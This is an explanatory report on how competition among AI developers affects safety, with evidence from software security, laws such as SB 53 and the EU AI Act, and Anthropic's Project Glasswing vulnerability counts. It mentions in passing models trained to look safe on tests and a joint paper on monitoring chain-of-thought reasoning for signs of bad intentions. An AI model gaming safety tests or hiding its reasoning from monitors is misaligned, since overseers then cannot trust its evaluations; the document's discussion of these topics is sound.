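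Developers have also been testing some models for less time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can save time on tests that people already know to run, but it is less likely to replace the time they need to discover problems nobody had thought to test for. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing the usual document describing its tests.

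Outside ratings of safety differ widely between competing companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) failed. No company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI beyond human control. The panel relied heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company could receive a worse grade than its practices deserve.

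Tests of AI models show similar differences. When the safety organisation SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 risky requests about cyberattacks and biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyberattack test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

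All of these companies compete in much the same market, so the number of competitors can't explain why some are so much more careful than others. Being ahead may explain some of the leading companies' extra care, as in the race models. But those companies are also richer and more exposed to Western governments and journalists, and some of their founders chose the work because they feared AI. These differences would affect how careful the companies are even without a race.

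### Rivals that copied each other's precautions

Competition among AI developers has also spread good practices. Anthropic published the first major framework for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Once one company has published a framework, customers, employees and ministers can ask the others for theirs. This puts more pressure on companies to have a framework than to have a good one, and the clauses about less careful rivals have spread along with the frameworks.

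Some companies have accepted commercial disadvantages for the sake of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, although a stricter model was likely to annoy some customers. Even Z.ai, which the panel had given a failing grade, initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners.

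Rivals have an incentive to find faults in each other's products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made them less useful. A company testing only its own models might have considered either weakness normal.

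A company's disclosure can also prompt competitors to check themselves, as Anthropic did after OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach. Competitors sometimes do research together too. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere published a paper on chain of thought, the written reasoning many models produce before answering. They asked developers to keep this reasoning readable so people can monitor it for signs of bad intentions.

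Cooperation seems easiest when it requires little sacrifice or makes everyone look responsible. Sharing a test does not slow a product's release, and joint research can help every participant build a more reliable model. Cooperation is harder when a precaution would delay a valuable product, and the frameworks tend to allow exceptions for competition in such cases. Still, the additional safeguards of 2025 show that competitors don't always drop a burdensome precaution at the first opportunity.

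None of this shows what would happen if there were more or fewer developers. Bennett and colleagues could compare thousands of garages with different numbers of nearby competitors, but AI developers sell to the whole world, so at any moment they all face roughly the same competition. Comparing one year with another doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. Between 2023 and 2026, models became far more capable, the sums at stake grew enormously, and governments passed their first laws on frontier AI. Any of these changes could lead a company to add safeguards or rewrite a promise.

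The number of developers is also a poor measure of competitive pressure, which depends on how closely matched the developers are. If a frontier developer closed or merged with another, researchers could compare the remaining companies' testing before and after, but with so few companies, a single event would prove little. The evidence from AI companies shows that they watch their rivals and respond to them, sometimes by taking more care and sometimes less. The claim that an additional developer makes the others less careful rests mainly on theoretical models and comparisons with other industries.

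### Laws that set a common minimum

A law that applies to every competitor can remove the advantage of skipping a particular precaution, as a minimum level of safety does in the race equations. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most of the precautions companies took were voluntary, but that a few governments had begun to require some of them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

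These two laws do more to make developers' safety practices visible than to set how careful developers must be. A company that quietly skips a test it has promised now breaks the law, which was not true when frameworks were voluntary. But the company still largely decides what to promise. Under SB 53, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals remains lawful. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since vague commitments are much harder to break than precise ones.

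The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, and to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose across society. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, even if the model is open-weight. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A developer that expected to win a market worth hundreds of billions by releasing a month early might regard the New York fine as a minor expense, though it would probably care more about the bad publicity.

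Competition made New York's garages more lenient despite active enforcement. Inspectors audited every garage at least once in 2010, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The effect was strongest for older cars, whose results were easiest to manipulate because the rules allowed them more incomplete self-checks. A minimum standard for AI will similarly depend on tests that developers can't easily pass by training models to look safe, because companies will otherwise compete to pass at the lowest cost.

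The laws also leave out some of the developers most likely to cut corners on safety. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it has much revenue, so under California's SB 53 it would owe a shorter report on each new model but no full framework. A foreign company can avoid the EU's rules by not offering its model there, although people elsewhere may still use the model and be harmed by it. The EU's law exempts models used only for military purposes. It also places most duties on models that a company brings to market, so it regulates systems used only inside the company less strictly. SB 53 covers internal use better, because it requires the framework to address catastrophic risks from such use.

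Open-weight models create another gap because anyone can remove a safeguard that the law required at release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones (The Next Web). The companies that publish open models are often trying to catch up, and they have the most to gain from offering what the leaders refuse to offer. In New York, the newest garages responded to competition with the most leniency, and a revenue threshold exempts the AI developers that most resemble those garages.

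## Software studies of whether many eyes find flaws

Pressure from rivals affects how many flaws developers introduce into their systems, while supporters of openness argue mainly about how those flaws are found. Most of their evidence comes from software, because programmers were publishing source code long before companies released model weights.

### Raymond's claim

The best-known form of the many-eyes claim comes from the programmer Eric Raymond (1997), who wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. His fuller version says that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly diagnose almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. A bug is any fault in a program, and only some bugs are vulnerabilities.

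Raymond's argument is partly about chance. A complicated bug can cause several symptoms, and nobody knows in advance which one will be easiest to trace to the fault. If a hundred people each try a different route, one of them will probably pick an easy one. Testers also need little coordination, because they report to a core of typically one to three developers and hardly deal with each other. Adding people to the core takes more coordination than adding testers. If everyone in a group of n must talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

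Torvalds himself thought that finding a problem was harder than fixing it, and that different people usually did the two jobs.

Raymond cited the reliability of Linux and his experience with his own email program, fetchmail, which attracted almost 300 testers. Neither is strong evidence about security. Users notice ordinary bugs and complain about them, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so somebody has to look for it.

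Linus's law contains two claims. The first is that more people can examine code when it is public, which is obviously true. The second is that more people do examine it and recognize the vulnerabilities they see.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Attackers can read public code as easily as defenders can. In 2002 the security researcher Ross Anderson proved that, under certain assumptions, publishing code helps both sides equally. His paper *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from a standard model of how testing makes programs more reliable.

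Suppose that a random test reveals flaw number i with probability Eᵢ. The chance that this flaw survives t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up all the flaws gives the chance that the next test reveals one:

sum of Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

After t tests, the chance that an attacker's next attempt succeeds is approximately K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing therefore roughly halves that chance. The approximation works for a large program whose flaws range from very easy to very hard to find. Testing soon removes the easy ones, and the very hard ones almost never show up, so most of the remaining danger comes from flaws that take roughly t tests to find.

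Now suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' t tests achieve only as much as t/λ tests with the code would have, so they leave more flaws behind. But each attempt by an attacker is also λ times less effective:

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The λ cancels. For example, let K be 1 and measure testing in hours. If defenders test open code for 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw the defenders missed. If hiding the code makes flaws five times harder to find, the same testing finds only as many flaws as 2,000 hours of testing open code. An attacker who had the code would then need about 2,000 hours, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

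In this model, security in the long run depends heavily on how much defenders look for flaws (*t*), but not on how easily people can look (*λ*). If attackers make *a* attempts a month, they can expect about *aK/t* successes, so publishing the code improves security if it increases defenders' work by a larger proportion than attackers' work. If it doubles both, the risk stays the same.

The effects cancel only if both sides work under the same conditions. If a company's staff test for 10,000 hours with the code and attackers don't have it, an attacker in the example needs 50,000 hours. Anderson replies that a large commercial product has tens of thousands of outside testers who, even without the code, soon do far more testing than the staff. That reply is weaker for a product with few outside testers. A closed AI developer may also keep some of the advantage over attackers, since its staff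 can examine weights that attackers can't.

### What breaks the symmetry

The proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. Anderson meant the theorem to direct attention to the ways real systems don't meet these conditions.

Some of the differences favour open code. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may write it more carefully, which lowers K, while commercial deadlines can make even good programmers careless. Users of open programs may also be better at reporting problems. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had much more testing. He inferred that better code or more effective testing made up for Linux having fewer users. But the comparison is weak,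 because fewer people may have been searching for vulnerabilities in Linux.

Other differences favour attackers. Each component's security depends on the scrutiny it actually receives, but volunteers tend to fix whatever irritates them. Few will spend months on the part of Linux that handles smartcards, but a hostile government might. Anderson compares this to the Wild West, where bandits could gather to rob any one bank while the sheriff's men had to defend them all.

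Attackers also benefit when a program has many flaws that are each very hard to find. Suppose it has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only one in a thousand.

Flaws may also be related, so that one discovery leads to many others. Banks protected the PINs of cash cards with specialised processors that had a good security record over about 20 years of use, mostly because hardly anyone outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

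### How long vulnerabilities survive

If enough people really do look, vulnerabilities in popular open programs should not last long. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open projects and could estimate the lifetimes of 5,436. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years. It varied widely between projects:

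| Project | Purpose | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser, the basis of Google Chrome | 2.1 years |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL | Encryption of internet connections | 7.1 years |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 years |
| tcpdump | Recording of network traffic | 8.7 years |

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated when each vulnerability began by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last changed the lines in and around its fix. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, and it overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days. Estimates for single vulnerabilities could be wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

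The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. Of the vulnerabilities that somebody eventually finds, about a fifth of those remaining disappear each year, whether they are new or five years old. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Linus's law, on which somebody should understand almost every problem quickly. It also fits poorly with Anderson's model, in which people find the easy flaws first and take longer and longer to find the rest.

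Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against ranking projects by these figures, because vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the age of the code. A five-year-old program can't contain a ten-year-old flaw. The average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year also rose by about 43 days a year, probably because developers kept adding new ones while the code as a whole grew older. In some projects, including Chromium, the code has been ageing faster than the vulnerabilities found in it, which may mean that the oldest parts are gradually becoming safe.

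Automated testing had no visible effect on how long vulnerabilities lasted. Fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many unusual inputs to make it fail, came into wide use on open software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to shorten the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux, because fuzzers are good at finding them, but these errors followed the same trend as other vulnerabilities. Average lifetimes can hide fuzzing's successes, however. One fuzzer had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most never entered the vulnerability database, in some cases because developers fixed the bug before the next release. Fuzzers also kept finding very old flaws, including two that had survived for more than 13 years, and each such discovery raises the average lifetime.

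The average lifetime can therefore mislead, because it includes only flaws that somebody found. Two projects might each start with ten flaws. The first finds two after a year and never finds the other eight, so its average lifetime is one year. The second finds two after a year and the other eight after six years, so its average is five years. The second project looks five times worse by this measure, even though it is much safer. The records also don't show whether an attacker used a flaw before a defender reported it.

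All 11 projects are open, so the study can't show whether four years is better or worse than the figure for closed software. A comparison of 17 open and closed packages measures how often people disclose and patch flaws, not how long the flaws stayed hidden.

### Whether old code becomes safer

Even if flaws last for years, steady inspection could still reduce how many remain. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers make security a priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005, 62% of which had been in the code from the start of the study. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

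The improvement was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original vulnerabilities, and Ozment and Schechter estimated from a statistical model that about a third were still undiscovered after seven and a half years. The model was the only one of the seven they tried that fitted acceptably. Its rate of discovery falls much as it does in Anderson's K/t.

Reports could also fall because people stop searching, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people searched or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The additional people may have found more flaws, or they may have been needed because there were more flaws to fix. Either way, the number of fixes may depend as much on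 effort as on the state of the code.

Not every program shows the same decline. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates for when vulnerabilities entered the code, which is a good reason to trust their result for OpenBSD. But they chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard on security, and those developers had audited the code extensively before the study began. The decline is therefore stronger evidence that sustained inspection by people who know what to look for reduces vulnerabilities than that publishing the code does so by itself.

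In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell as both programs aged. New code was not clearly safer than earlier code had been when it was new, so the improvement seems to have come from repairs. Some of the apparent improvement may be an illusion, because people have had less time to find flaws in recent versions.

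Shi and colleagues compared the first nine years of Firefox and OpenBSD. Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code, but they lasted less than half as long (549 days on average, against 1,227 in OpenBSD). Firefox may contain more flaws, but it also has far more users, offers rewards for finding vulnerabilities and attracts more attackers. More searching would both raise the count and shorten the time vulnerabilities last, so a high count can be a sign of good inspection.

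Estimated lifetimes depend heavily on how researchers date a flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated an average of 1,339 days for Firefox, more than twice the figure from Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues used the latest possible start date for each flaw and treated any flaw older than the 2011 version as having started with that version.

### Inspectors and contributors

An open project can let everyone read its code without letting everyone change it. The distinction matters because contributors can add flaws, while reviewers can only miss them. If n contributors each introduce p flaws on average, and each of m reviewers independently catches a share d of them, then

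flaws that remain = np(1 − d)ᵐ

Going from one contributor to six multiplies the number of flaws by six. If each reviewer catches 20% of the flaws, it takes eight more reviewers to bring the number back to its original level. It takes more than eight if the reviewers overlook the same things, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

In his doctoral research, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely studied the contributors to Linux, PHP and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. He found that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release. The Linux data covered 557 developers and 10,454 files, and about 3% of the files later needed a security fix. Files were also more often vulnerable if the people who changed them were working on many other files at the same time. Meneely suggests that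 having many contributors may make code worse when none of them gives a file enough attention.

A simpler explanation is that six people usually make more changes than one, and every change is a chance to make a mistake, even if they cooperate perfectly. Another is that important and complicated files attract more developers and would be harder to get right in any case. Such files also attract more people who search for vulnerabilities. Meneely calls files with no known vulnerabilities "neutral" instead of safe, because they may contain undiscovered flaws.

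In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size.

This result counts against the idea that having many reviewers is enough to catch flaws. Reviewers may relax if they expect someone else to read carefully. But the result doesn't show that adding reviewers does harm, because a programmer who is worried about a change will probably ask more people to check it.

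Reviewers' experience made more difference. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Projects probably assign such reviewers to their riskiest files, so the true benefit may be larger than the measured one. Meneely and colleagues also found more risk where collaborators did not know each other well.

For AI, these results support letting skilled outsiders inspect a model more than they support inviting large numbers of people to look at it. They provide little evidence on whether more companies should build models, because the software studies concern many people changing the same file, whereas rival AI companies mostly train separate models. A mistake by one company does not enter the others' weights unless they share data, methods or outputs.

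### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

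A member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the code containing the flaw now known as Heartbleed and missed it. The code was public, but more than two years passed before anyone reported the flaw, in April 2014. By then it affected roughly half a million websites.

Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon then found Heartbleed independently at about the same time. Mehta was auditing the source code, while Codenomicon's engineers were improving a testing tool. The flaw was evidently easy enough to find once skilled people searched in the right place, but few had been paid to do so. OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time, although some of the richest companies in the world relied on it. Each company could benefit from an inspection that another paid for, so each had a reason to wait. After Heartbleed, several large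 companies contributed money to OpenSSL and similar projects.

Heartbleed went unnoticed for less than a third of the seven years that flaws in OpenSSL lasted on average. It became notorious because of the damage it could do, and less dangerous flaws in the same code had escaped notice for much longer. Public code allows volunteers and companies to look for flaws, and AI tools may reduce the work involved, but somebody still has to decide that the search is worth doing.

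### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but in 2024 someone exploited an open project's need for volunteers to plant a flaw deliberately in xz, a set of file-compression programs that most versions of Linux include. A single volunteer maintained xz in his spare time. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one containing a backdoor, a hidden means of access that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers through the program that handles remote logins.

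Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in xz, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not their stable versions, which most servers run.

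Freund noticed a symptom that a user of a closed program could also have noticed. Openness then helped him investigate without asking anyone's permission, but he still had to do more than read the public source. Jia Tan had disguised most of the backdoor as test data, and the script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the project's public repository, so someone who carefully read every line of the repository would still have missed part of the attack.

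The attack depended on control over releases, which reading the code does not give anyone. A project with public code can still require two trusted people to approve each release, though that is difficult when it has only one maintainer. Closed development has similar weaknesses. In 2020, intruders added a backdoor to Orion, SolarWinds' closed network-management product, and thousands of customers installed it months before anyone raised the alarm.

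Freund's discovery also depended heavily on luck. If the backdoor had run a little faster, he might never have investigated, and xz would still have no backdoor on record.

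## Software studies of how fast flaws are fixed

A flaw's patch latency is the time from its discovery until users install a fix, and they remain exposed throughout. Developers mostly control the time it takes to write the fix, and users the time it takes to install it. If a developer takes 20 days to write a fix and a company takes another 90 to install it, the company is exposed for 110 days. Halving the developer's delay would cut this to 100 days, while halving the company's would cut it to 65.

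### Open and closed vendors

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open and nine closed software packages. Schryen listed each package's published vulnerabilities up to the end of January 2009 and looked for patches until four weeks later. In the median open package, 17.6% of the vulnerabilities had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed package. The shares varied widely:

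| Purpose | Open package | Unpatched | Closed package | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Firefox 2 | 20% | Internet Explorer 7 | 66% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | 5% | Outlook Express 6 | 65% |
| Web server | Apache 2 | 26% | Microsoft IIS 5 | 48% |
| Office software | OpenOffice 2 | 21% | Microsoft Office 2003 | 4% |
| Operating system | Debian 3.1 | 14% | Mac OS X 10.2 | 7% |
| Database | PostgreSQL 8 | 12% | Oracle 10g | 13% |

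Six of the nine closed-source packages came from Microsoft, so their median mostly reflects one company's choices. Microsoft patched nearly all the flaws in Office but only a third of those in Internet Explorer. Apple and Oracle each left a smaller share of flaws unpatched than the median for open-source packages. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open.

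Openness may still prevent the worst cases of flaws going unpatched. No open package had more than 26% of its flaws unpatched, while three closed ones had almost half or more. Outsiders may fix open code when its developers don't, but eight packages are too few to establish that.

The typical severity of flaws was 5.7 out of 10 in open packages and 6.8 in closed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The flaws Microsoft left unpatched were mostly the milder ones. In Windows 2000, the median severity was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.1 for unpatched ones, so the share left unpatched overstates the danger. Schryen also points out that neglecting flaws can be profitable for a vendor, because customers bear most of the cost of an attack and the vendor loses little if its competitors are just as slow.

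Schryen measured how many flaws had no patch but not how long the patches took, because the vulnerability database did not reliably record when each flaw became public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) did measure patch delays. It found that open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source ones, and that once a flaw became public, its vendor was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

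If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, customers wait 100 days on average. If public disclosure of the flaw raises that chance to 2.5%, they wait 40 days. Disclosure can put this pressure on a closed vendor without anyone seeing its source code. But attackers also read disclosures, so all of them know about the flaw during those 40 days. Whether customers are better off depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw on their own during the 100-day wait.

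### Faulty fixes and early warnings to attackers

In 2017 Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They started from the 80,741 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and kept about 3,100 that linked to the code change that fixed the flaw. A third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years, which fits the long vulnerability lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues later measured.

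About 7% of the fixes did not completely close the security hole, and nearly 5% harmed the software. An incomplete fix leaves users partly exposed while showing attackers where to look. A company whose software was damaged by a patch has some reason to test the next one before installing it.

Li and Paxson also found that attackers could often get a head start of weeks to months by watching an open project's public repository, the online store that shows every change to its code. Developers often add a fix to the repository before they announce the flaw and release a new version. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the code before and after the change, work out what was wrong, and attack people who have no update to install.

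A closed vendor prepares its fix in private, which is an advantage because attackers usually see the fix no earlier than customers do. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, but by then customers can install the patch. An open project can get much of the same benefit by preparing a fix privately and publishing it on the day of the release, as long as the people who run the project have time to coordinate the two.

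Some fixes in open projects never reach users. Developers normally work on a main version of the code and publish numbered releases from it. When they fix a flaw in the main version, they also have to copy the fix into the releases people still use, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, said that many well-known projects had missed this step and that an automated search had found missing backports "in the thousands".

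According to Nisimi, the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Many named the security advisory in their description of the change, which made the gap easy for Nisimi to find and would make it just as easy for an attacker. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Nisimi works for a company that sells security products. Nisimi also did not say how many fixes the search covered, so the thousands found could be a large or a small share.

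### Waiting for users to install

Orca Security's *2026 State of Application Security Report* (2026) gives some idea of how long users take to install fixes. Williams (2026), in *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*, reports that the data came from the systems of 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe. Of these organisations, 77% had left serious vulnerabilities for more than 90 days in their containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs. Half still had software affected by Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool, although the tool's developers had released a fix for it in December 2021.

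The 77% figure sounds worse than it is, because large organisations will almost inevitably be counted in it. If an organisation runs 1,000 containers and has a 99.9% chance of fixing each one in time, it still has a 63% chance of missing at least one. Orca also has an interest in high figures, because it sells tools that find such problems. The Log4Shell figure is harder to discount, because hardly any flaw has had more publicity and a fix had been available for over four years.

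Installing every update immediately is also risky. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* describes recent attacks in which criminals put malicious code into new versions of popular software libraries, which organisations then installed. Half of the organisations that Datadog studied used some libraries within a day of their release. The xz backdoor did not reach the stable versions of Linux because they had not yet adopted the new release. Ideally a company would install security fixes at once and delay other updates, but a single release often contains both.

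This delay depends more on who runs the program than on whether its code is open, which probably has little effect. A company that runs its software on its own servers, as closed AI developers do, can update every user at once, even if it publishes the code. When customers run a program on their own computers, its maker has to wait for them to install the update, whether the code is open or closed.

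### Project Glasswing

Until recently, finding vulnerabilities took a lot of skilled labour, which limited the number of reports. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a non-public model that was unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the scan had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

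Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, but only 97 had a patch, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic explained that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix, and that some projects patch flaws without announcing it. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would be the quickest to fix.

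Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, the scans added about 91 candidates a day, Anthropic made 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws Anthropic had already reported, although not every report needs a patch.

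The 90-day period can no longer explain the low share. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates, and maintainers may have rejected others or fixed them quietly, but many real flaws still seem to have been left unrepaired.

### The dispute over the counts

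The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, and says this looks like a staggering failure. But maintainers had received only 5,087 of those findings and couldn't be expected to fix the others, most of which were still waiting to be checked.

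Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger, which gives the status of 7,349 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity also counted 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but that were not marked as fixed in the ledger. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports, so the two counts seem to cover the same reports. Roughly 400 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched do not yet appear as fixed in the ledger.

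Anthropic has not explained the gap. The most likely cause is that it withholds most details of a finding until the developer's time to fix it privately has run out. Garrity's own tracking also suggests that 217 is too low. It includes 442 published vulnerability records credited to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such a record once they have a fix.

Neither total seems to include most of the flaws Glasswing's partners fixed in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

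The ledger marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic itself had listed twice. Garrity misread them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. The duplicates do show that Anthropic's earlier totals were too high, and the company lowered three of them in November. Its latest accuracy figure, 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed, also needs care because it counts duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers decide not to fix.

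Garrity also pointed to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg later explained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how the maintainers had judged all 45 reports in that batch. Five described vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 described ordinary bugs, and three described no bug. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

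So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only one in nine identified a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, considered the reports good but thought they called things vulnerabilities far too readily. He added that curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as one. The reports came from OSS Scanner, a service that sends Anthropic's findings to maintainers without an outside check. They therefore don't contradict the accuracy figure for findings that security firms had reviewed. Curl's code may also be cleaner than most. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some experts gave this explanation when an earlier test of Mythos found a single minor flaw.

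In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) made a more general complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that there was "something fishy about the data" because almost none of the flaws had a patch and Anthropic would not release details. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the report that would change if anyone altered a word. Once the full report appears, anyone can check it against the hash, so Anthropic can't rewrite its findings later without detection. But the hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious, and about 30,000 candidates are not in the ledger.

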